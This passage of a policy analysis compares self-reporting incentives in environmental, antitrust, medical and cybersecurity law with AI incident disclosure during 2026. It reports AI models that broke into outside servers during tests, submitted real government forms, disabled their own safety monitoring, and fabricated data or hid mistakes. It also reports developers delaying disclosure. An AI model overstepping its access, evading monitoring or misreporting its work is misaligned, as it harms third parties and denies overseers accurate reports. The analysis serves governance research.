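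Toffel and Short then asked whether facilities behaved better after reporting themselves. They matched 688 self-reporting facilities with others in the same industry that had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. They followed the full sample of 19,986 facilities for up to five years. Among facilities that had to report accidental and other one-time releases of toxic chemicals, self-reporters had 20% fewer such releases than expected from their matches, a drop of about 0.35 a year from an average of 1.7. Regulators also inspected self-reporters 17% less often.

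Both averages combine facilities with very different results. Among facilities with clean recent records, releases and inspections each fell by 23%. Among those with recent violations, neither change was statistically significant. So a disclosure was a good sign from a facility with a good record but not very informative from one with a bad record, and inspectors seem to have treated it that way. The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), also reports that self-reporters later complied better with the rules.

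Matching can't show what caused the improvement. A new manager might decide to clean up a plant and report its old violations at the same time, in which case the plant would have improved without the policy. The facilities also supplied their own release data. And a compliance record can look better because inspectors visit less often and so find fewer violations.

### Cartels give each member a reason to confess first

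A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree on prices or divide up a market. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first member to confess, provided it comes forward before an investigation starts and meets certain other conditions. Members that confess later can at most get a reduced penalty.

Suppose two companies in a cartel each face a $100 million fine and $20 million in lawsuits if they are caught, and the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering the cartel without help. The first to confess pays only the $20 million. If each company is certain the other won't confess, silence costs it $12 million on average, so both stay silent. But if one company thinks there is also a 10% chance that its partner will confess, the chance of exposure rises to 19%, silence costs $22.8 million on average, and confessing becomes cheaper. The partner can make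 the same calculation, which gives the first company more reason to confess quickly.

The race to confess requires at least two guilty parties who each know enough to expose the other. A company acting alone has no partner who might confess first, so its expected cost of silence stays at $12 million, and offering it the same immunity would not be enough to make it confess.

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) studied 20 years of US cartel prosecutions. The number of cartels discovered rose after the 1993 leniency policy began, then fell below its earlier level. This pattern is consistent with immunity first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones. Miller estimated that leniency cut the cartel formation rate by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%. But nobody can count cartels that were never discovered, so these figures depend on the assumptions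 of Miller's model.

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the researchers see every cartel. In *Trust, Leniency, and Deterrence* (2015), Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had volunteers play companies that could fix prices. When the first to report received immunity, a high fine strongly deterred cartels even if the authorities had no chance of discovering one themselves, because players feared that their partners would report them. Volunteers playing for small sums may behave differently from executives, but the experiment isolates a case in which a heavier penalty makes confession more attractive, since only those who fail to report first pay it.

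Congress also limited what a company that confesses can owe in private lawsuits. Plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can normally collect three times their losses, and can demand the whole cartel's damages from any one member. Under a 2004 law, a company that receives leniency and helps the plaintiffs pays only the actual damages from its own sales. Victims still receive compensation, but the company that confessed pays much less than its partners might.

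### Hospitals protected reports and offered compensation

Since 2005, US federal law has let hospitals send safety reports to specialized patient safety organizations without making those reports available to people who sue. The patient's medical record stays available, so a plaintiff can still prove what happened. This protection is similar to a use limit. It removes one reason not to report, but there is little good evidence on how many additional reports it has produced.

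The evidence on a related reform is stronger but discouraging. Most US states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) used a national insurer's records to compare malpractice claims against doctors with and without these laws. The laws made no substantial difference for surgeons. Other doctors became more likely to be sued, and the average payment on their claims rose. One explanation is that an apology alerts patients to an error they would otherwise have missed, and they can then look for other evidence. Arlen and Kraakman raised the same objection to limits on using a company's disclosures against it.

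Some hospitals went further by telling patients about errors and offering compensation. The University of Michigan's health system began doing this in 2001. It investigated each case, explained its findings, offered compensation if its care had been at fault, and defended itself if not. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman et al., 2010) compared the years before and after the change. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. Liability costs also fell.

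Malpractice claims were also declining elsewhere in Michigan during part of that period, and the study had no comparison hospitals. The health system also employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could make an offer without persuading an outside insurer.

A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals did include comparison hospitals. Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) found that claims and legal defense costs trended better at some of the four after they adopted a similar program, and that compensation costs did not change significantly. Liability did not get worse at any of them. This is somewhat reassuring for hospitals considering disclosure, though they shouldn't expect Michigan's results.

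### Cybersecurity laws require reports and protect them

Kesari's study of data breach laws is among the best evidence that mandatory reporting can reduce harm. Using complaints from a federal consumer database, it found a 10.1% drop in identity theft complaints where companies had to notify state attorneys general. States adopted their laws at different times. Kesari compared each state that added the duty with a mix of states that had not, weighted so that the mix's earlier complaint rates closely followed that state's.

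Laws that required companies to notify only consumers had smaller effects. Perhaps companies protected data more carefully when they knew that an official who could investigate them would hear of a breach. The method can't fully separate the effect of the reporting duty from that of other measures a state adopted at about the same time, and many victims of identity theft never complain to the government. Kesari studied the combined effect of the duty and the threat of enforcement, so the result can't show whether leniency for companies that report would have helped or hurt.

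A federal law from 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, combines a duty to report with protection for the report. It covers companies in sectors such as energy and finance, which must tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about a serious attack within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24. Several rules limit what others can do with the report:

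- Regulators generally may not punish a company using information they obtained only from its report.
- Plaintiffs may not use the report as evidence, or obtain documents that the company created solely to prepare it.
- Nobody can sue a company for having filed a report, though victims can still sue over the attack itself.
- The public can't obtain the report under freedom of information law.

A company that stays silent gets worse treatment. If CISA suspects an unreported attack and the company doesn't answer its questions, the agency can issue a subpoena. CISA may then pass what it learns to prosecutors and regulators, who may use it against the company. The law therefore makes reporting safer and silence riskier, much as Denmark did for its air traffic controllers.

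The duty to report begins only when a final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the law's October 2025 deadline, and then set a target of May 2026. Even on that schedule, it is too early to know whether the protections lead to fuller or faster reports.

### Which of these cases resemble AI?

The EPA's program is probably the closest parallel to AI safety disclosure. A company examines its own operations, finds something an inspector might have missed, and decides whether to tell an agency that can fine it. The results suggest that an AI regulator offering leniency should also carry out inspections, and that it should not relax its scrutiny of a developer with a poor record just because the developer disclosed something. But EPA inspectors can take samples from a river, while a model's escape from a test environment may leave evidence only in the developer's logs.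 The EPA could also compare thousands of facilities, and there are too few frontier developers for a similar statistical study.

The railroads are an example of a protected reporting channel that needed the consent of everyone with the power to punish. An AI regulator would likewise need foreign regulators to agree before it could promise a developer full protection. The small railroad's worry about confidentiality also applies to frontier developers, because there are so few of them.

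A race to confess would be hard to reproduce for most AI incidents because a developer usually has no guilty partner. The outside company that built the exercises behind the 2026 break-ins could have reported them, but immunity gives a company little reason to report if it doesn't expect punishment. Michigan's approach would be easier to copy. A developer whose model broke into another organization's servers could explain what happened and offer to pay for the damage before anyone sued.

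That approach is of little use after a near miss, when there is usually nobody to compensate. None of these studies measures how often companies voluntarily report a dangerous finding that has harmed nobody and broken no rule. C3RS comes closest because it collects reports of unsafe conditions as well as mistakes, but those reports come from employees rather than companies.

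## What did AI developers disclose in 2026, and what happened to them afterward?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledged that their models had entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. Authorities in the United States and Europe sought documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed the most, and both companies kept publishing reports. But outsiders forced several of the disclosures, and nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents remain unreported.

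### How long each disclosure took

| Case | When it happened | Developer found it | Developer told those affected | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 8–13 | July 19 | July 20 | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
| Anthropic's models and three organizations | From April | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | By late July | By September 18 | September 18 |
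| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | Mid-August | September 10 | September 23 |
| Anthropic's model and the US visa forms | May and August | By October 9 | By October 9 | October 9 |
| Anthropic's model and the police tip | July | Late September | Early October | October 9 |

A developer can be slow to notice an incident, or slow to report it after noticing. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that its model had gotten into the Medicare portal, but the company didn't know for about two months of that time. Philadelphia police criticized a delay of roughly two months in reporting the false homicide tip. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic detected the tip only in late September and told the police in early October, so most of that delay came from poor detection.

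Penalties for concealment would shorten only the time between discovering a problem and disclosing it. How long discovery takes depends on how well a company monitors its models, and Arlen and Kraakman's default penalty would also cover that monitoring.

### Incidents that other people knew about

Hugging Face detected and stopped the July attack itself. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had told law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, told Hugging Face on July 20, and went public on July 21. OpenAI (2026) said its models had been searching for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and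 downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the intrusion on July 11, while by OpenAI's own dates, it notified Hugging Face one day after detecting the intrusion. The figures are compatible because the ten days include the time OpenAI took to notice. The one-day figure measures how quickly OpenAI came forward once it knew.

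OpenAI admitted in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced the activity to a test but decided not to stop it. On July 5 they took a compromised internal system offline. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents reached the public internet the next day. Before July 8, this was the kind of near miss that a regulator would want to hear about, and only OpenAI could have reported it.

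After the July 21 announcement, OpenAI faced pressure from within the industry to release more details and promised to publish a technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On August 26, the company published a 37-page report alongside an analysis by two outside research groups. It had asked those groups to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and that period excludes the June alert.

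OpenAI was much slower to acknowledge a different episode. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had been almost dormant for a decade. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed that its agents had been writing to outside websites, and promised a framework for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

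Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. In the same article, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation. OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because it harmed a third party, whereas the wiki posts had seemed like a research finding.

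Google also kept an incident from the public because of how the company classified it. In May, its Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, the outside firm that also built the exercises in which Claude broke into other organizations. Irregular told Sabin (2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*) that the same security issues caused both sets of incidents and that it had notified the developers in late July. Google contacted the three companies but told the public only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked in September. Fischer and Presta (2026) put the delay at nearly two months in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis.

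Google said the episode was not an example of misalignment, the failure of an AI system to follow human values and safety goals. According to Google, Gemini had mistaken the companies for part of the exercise and stopped when it recognized that they were real. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, says in Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) that the model "acted appropriately."

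Anthropic made a similar argument in July, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it published them anyway. By the end of August, it believed the incidents also reflected two alignment problems: a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. A developer's first classification of an incident can therefore be wrong, or at least incomplete, which makes it a poor basis for deciding whether to disclose the incident.

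### Incidents that only the developer had noticed

Anthropic started searching its test records two days after OpenAI's announcement, found the first three break-ins by July 24 and published them on July 30. In the most serious one, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic said it was following a "blameless postmortem" approach, in which it planned its fixes as if it were solely responsible, although the faulty exercises belonged to its partner. It encouraged other developers to search their records too.

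The victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so it could perhaps have kept quiet for some time. OpenAI's example may have made publishing easier, since the second company to admit a problem probably attracts less blame than the first, and readers can compare the two. In the following weeks, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Google had heard from Irregular at about the same time but didn't follow with a disclosure.

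Besides halting its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to adopt stricter practices.

The Australian case went less smoothly. In mid-August, while reviewing old training and test activity after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

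OpenAI waited until September 10 to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) describes the notice as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency read it on September 11, told the government's cybersecurity experts on September 15, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Official emails and texts also show delays within the government, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

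Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at the United Nations on September 23. He complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). He also ordered a forensic investigation and expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Open Magazine, *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*, 2026).

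OpenAI apologized on September 29. It said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, but had wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account. It agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). Albanese's tone then softened. He called the company very constructive and open in its dealings with the government since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

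OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of detecting suspicious activity, but took nearly four weeks to tell Australia. The reporting inequality suggests one reason. Hugging Face had called in law enforcement and was looking for the attacker, whereas Services Australia didn't know that anything had happened, so the Australian breach was less likely to be discovered if OpenAI stayed silent. A more innocent explanation is that an event from two months earlier may have taken longer to reconstruct. Two cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. OpenAI did eventually report the Medicare breach, which the Australian authorities might never have found on their own.

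Anthropic's October report, described at the start, drew the broadest official response. One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When it failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had remained secure. Anthropic itself told the government about the applications.

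The White House's newly created task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to the report by telling all AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) quotes a description of Anthropic's models' use of government systems as "fraudulent". According to Hoefer, within about a week the task force had put an official in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies had published voluntary practices for handling incidents and near misses and sharing information about them.

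That is a harsh word for a company that came forward. But an instruction covering the whole industry also reduces the disadvantage of being the only company that discloses, as long as the government can tell when others ignore it.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On September 16, eleven days after acknowledging the wiki episode, OpenAI published the framework it had promised. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) outlines how the framework works.

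1. Any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it.
2. If the case is ready for disclosure, the company aims to publish it within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
3. A case that needs a larger investigation takes longer. This track is generally for complex cases involving third parties.
4. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.
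5. An employee who thinks a case should be public, but whom the reviewers overrule, can appeal to senior leadership.

OpenAI decides what qualifies at every step. If Reuters was right about the wiki episode, the leaders who would hear an employee's appeal had themselves kept an incident quiet. The framework also sets its shortest deadlines for cases that mostly stayed inside the company. The Medicare breach involved a third party, so it would probably have had a longer deadline.

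The framework covers events that outsiders would be unlikely to discover. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI released six cases with it, all involving unreleased models or training runs. In one, a model added instructions to its own notes to hide mistakes and invent missing data. In another, a model looking for earnings figures used an access key that somebody had exposed online, and made the figures up when it still couldn't find them. Several of these cases are close to dangerous findings.

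Sources differ on when the incidents occurred. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes behavior the company had observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025, eleven months before publication. Both can be true if OpenAI discovered the October incident much later.

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standards. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had already signed an EU code of practice that sets reporting deadlines.

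### What the FTC and the AI Office asked for

On October 14, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent formal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make executives testify. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

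The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer and said so two weeks before it issued the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Anthropic's October report therefore didn't cause the investigation, although the July disclosures may have. The demands gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. They don't mean that either company broke the law, but answering them is expensive and the answers could be used in court.

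The European record is less clear. The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU.

On October 14, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and requested more. Constantin adds that The Next Web had not verified this account. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, confirmed, also on October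 14, that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but she named no companies. A few days earlier, she had said that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

Fischer and Presta, citing Euronews, write that the AI Office "opened an investigation," but Virkkunen's statements confirm only requests for information, which a regulator can send without opening a formal case. It's unclear whether Euronews was describing the August 24 requests or later ones. If it was describing the August requests, the AI Office sent them before OpenAI had told Australia about Medicare and before the public knew about Google.

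These details affect how a developer would interpret the episode. Requests sent to every leading company create the same work for a developer whether or not it disclosed anything, while follow-up questions sent only to companies that volunteered documents create extra work for those that came forward. This episode may have involved both.

### Did scrutiny reduce disclosure?

Reports became more common after August, when the AI Office sent its first requests, and after the FTC confirmed its investigation around the start of October. If official scrutiny discouraged disclosure, they should have become rarer.

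OpenAI was already publishing some unflattering results before this. In July, it described models that had got out of their test environments, often to report that they had finished a task. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the admissions but pointed out that nobody would hear about models that escaped for other reasons and didn't announce it. OpenAI then published six cases in mid-September and 13 more over the following month. On October 20, six days after the FTC's demands, it described two more cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Anthropic published its report on government websites about a week after the FTC confirmed that it was investigating.

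This is some evidence against an immediate chilling effect, but it isn't very strong. OpenAI's framework allows it 12 business days or more to publish a case, so the October reports may have been in preparation before the demands arrived. Most of the 19 cases came from May and June, which suggests that the company was working through a backlog. The count also doesn't show whether the 19 reports cover nearly everything OpenAI found or only a small selection. Lawyers might also make reports vaguer without reducing their number.

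Other things changed over the same months, and any of them could have affected disclosure.

- **Pending laws.** New York and Illinois will start requiring reports of some incidents at the beginning of 2027. Developers may have been preparing for these laws, or trying to influence later ones. Chen said OpenAI hoped its disclosures would inform shared standards and regulations.
- **Stock offerings.** Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and filed its prospectus in October. Investors can sue over serious risks that a company hid from them, which favors disclosure, but bad news just before a sale can also lower the price.
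- **Outside discovery.** Hugging Face, the wiki researchers, *The Wall Street Journal* and the UK AI Security Institute each brought an incident to light or knew of one already.
- **More incidents to report.** Models became more capable, and developers searched old records much more thoroughly after July.

One reading of 2026 is that officials punished openness, and Hoefer comes closest to making this case. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The FTC's October 14 demands fit this reading because they went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had published detailed accounts. No one has reported a demand to Google, which had disclosed nothing until a newspaper contacted it.

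Still, Hoefer warns about an incentive and does not claim that disclosure has already fallen. The comparison with Google is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was far more serious than anything Google acknowledged, which gave the FTC good reason to begin with OpenAI. Meta disclosed its own break-ins and was not among the named recipients. In Australia, Albanese criticized OpenAI for reporting late and praised it once it cooperated, which is closer to punishing delay than openness.

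Fischer and Presta take the opposite view, that companies disclose too little when they can choose. They cite OpenAI's month-long wait before telling Australia and Google's silence until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The timing of OpenAI's framework also supports their view, since the company promised it one day after outside researchers published the wiki episode. Anthropic's reports fit less well, because the company voluntarily disclosed three break-ins that the victims it reached hadn't noticed, and then looked for more.

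So far, developers seem to have disclosed more because of pressure than because of punishment. Most of the pressure that demonstrably led to a disclosure came from victims, researchers, journalists and other developers. In terms of the reporting inequality, they made it more likely that a developer who stayed silent would be exposed. The record contains little evidence about the effect of fines, because the FTC and the AI Office were still collecting information. If either brings a case, developers will look closely at whether it penalizes the incident, the delay in reporting it, or something the company would have been safer not writing down.

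## Do current AI laws treat a developer that reports better than one that stays silent?

Current AI laws give a developer only a slight advantage for reporting over staying silent. California, New York, Illinois and the EU can all fine a developer for failing to report, so silence carries some risk. But California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act guarantee no benefit to a developer that comes forward, and the EU AI Act lets the regulator decide whether to be lenient toward model developers. The laws also require reports of so few events that a developer can often stay silent without breaking them.

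California's SB 53 is already in force, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains its text. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarizes. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU has separate rules for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and for companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants.

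| | California | New York | Illinois | EU: model developers (Articles 55, 101) | EU: high-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Essentially the same | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Near misses | Only some cases where a model deceives its developer | Same | Same | No | No |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 2, 10 or 15 days |
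| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the financial services department | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authority |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Same | Some information exempt | Officials must protect trade secrets and confidential data | Same |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same |
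| Lower penalty for reporters | None | None | None in LegiScan's summary | At the regulator's discretion | Self-reporting counts when authorities set a fine |
| Use limit | None | None | None in LegiScan's summary | None | None |

### The states' narrow definition

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It calls a developer "large" if its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A critical safety incident is any of four events:

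- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Behavior in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count.

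A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

The attack on Hugging Face was an unsupervised cyberattack, but it did far less than $1 billion in damage. California officials said it fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in any of the three states. The cases OpenAI described on October 20, in which agents weakened its safety monitoring, come closer to the fourth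 event, but they would qualify only if the agents had used deception and the behavior showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied reporting to harm on the scale of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The final version copied California's definition, including its one category that doesn't require harm.

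Dangerous findings also reach the states through summaries of developers' risk assessments. When a large developer releases a new model in California or New York, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. The developer writes these summaries, and they cover only the assessments it chose to carry out under its own safety policy, so it could easily reduce a worrying result to a sentence.

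A developer that voluntarily reports a near miss may get less protection from public disclosure than one that reports a disaster. Both states exempt "a report of a critical safety incident" from public-records requests, but a near miss usually isn't a critical safety incident, so the exemption might not cover a voluntary report of one. The state might still withhold the report on other grounds, such as trade secrecy, but a cautious lawyer would be unlikely to rely on that.

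### When the clock starts, and who sees the report

Suppose a frontier model running laboratory equipment overrides its operators' commands and injures a technician. Engineers find logs on Monday morning that strongly suggest this, and an internal committee confirms it on Friday. New York gives the developer 72 hours to report, starting when it has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the report is due on Thursday morning, before the committee has met. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the same starting point for the deadline in Illinois. California gives the developer 15 days from when it "discovers" the incident, and the developer could argue that it did so only on Friday.

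New York's wording makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting by putting off a conclusion, but it doesn't address a developer whose staff never read the logs.

The report can be brief. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A short statement limits what a prosecutor or plaintiff can use against the developer, but also what other developers can learn from it. Developers may amend a report later. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception should help a developer that reports early and gets some details wrong.

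Under California's SB 53, a developer's report goes to an emergency office that can't impose fines, since only the attorney general can sue for them. But either the office or the attorney general may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity. SB 53 doesn't restrict how recipients use the report, so the FTC, for example, could use it in an investigation.

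New York's office must consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can seek fines. In Illinois, the attorney general receives reports directly. None of the three states separates report collection from punishment as firmly as aviation does by having NASA collect reports.

The public-records exemptions keep a journalist or a rival from getting the report from the state, but they don't stop private lawsuits, and a plaintiff may still be able to obtain the developer's own copy through discovery. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave rights and remedies under other laws intact. The federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure limits the use of reports much more strictly than either of them.

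The insurance publisher IRMI notes that New York's RAISE Act, as enacted, bars private lawsuits over violations of the act itself. A person injured by a model can still sue over the injury.

### Europe's separate duties for models and high-risk systems

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. They must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The article sets no deadline in days and requires only that they report "without undue delay", as quoted in Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

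The code of practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines that the Act does not. Developers can choose to sign it as one way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to submit an initial report within a set time of learning that their model was involved in an incident: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

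Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Suppose a company uses a frontier model to build software that screens job applicants, and the software unlawfully rejects people with disabilities. The software company would have to report this under Article 73, and the model's developer might also have to report it to the AI Office under Article 55. The two companies could easily disagree about whether the model or the software was at fault, and each would know that the other's report might contradict its own.

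Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems is meant to warn authorities early about harmful patterns and to hold providers accountable. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems achieve both. The guidance makes the same authorities responsible for both purposes, so a company that reports an incident also gives them evidence against itself.

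The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems some credit for reporting their own violations. Under Article 99, national authorities setting a fine must consider how they learned of the violation, including whether the company reported it, and how far the company cooperated. The Act doesn't set the size of the reduction. Failing to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and companies may also face civil claims, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

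Article 101, which covers model developers, sets the same maximum fine but has a shorter list of considerations. The European Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, whether the fine is proportionate, and any commitments the developer made under the code of practice. Self-reporting isn't on the list. A developer that reports late could still argue that reporting shortened the violation, and the Commission is free to reward candor.

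According to act legal, the Commission makes clear in its reporting template for powerful general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is the one assurance the Commission has offered, and it does not limit how the report can be used. The AI Office may still use the facts in the report to open a case and may demand more documents.

### Was the Hugging Face attack a "serious incident"?

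Specialists disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack. In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for the claim that the definition "arguably wouldn't cover" the attack, which is nearly the opposite of what the article argues. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also doubts that the Act required a report.

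The Act defines a serious incident by four kinds of harm, which an AI system may cause directly or indirectly.

1. *Death or serious harm to health.* Nobody has reported either.
2. *Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.* Even if Hugging Face counted as critical infrastructure, it stopped the attack, and the disruption doesn't seem to have been irreversible.
3. *A breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights.* Data protection law is the obvious candidate. This would depend on whether the agents reached personal data, and Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks exposed none.
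4. *Serious harm to property or the environment.* The agents copied private code. Copying leaves the owner with the original, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it harms property, and then about whether the harm was serious.

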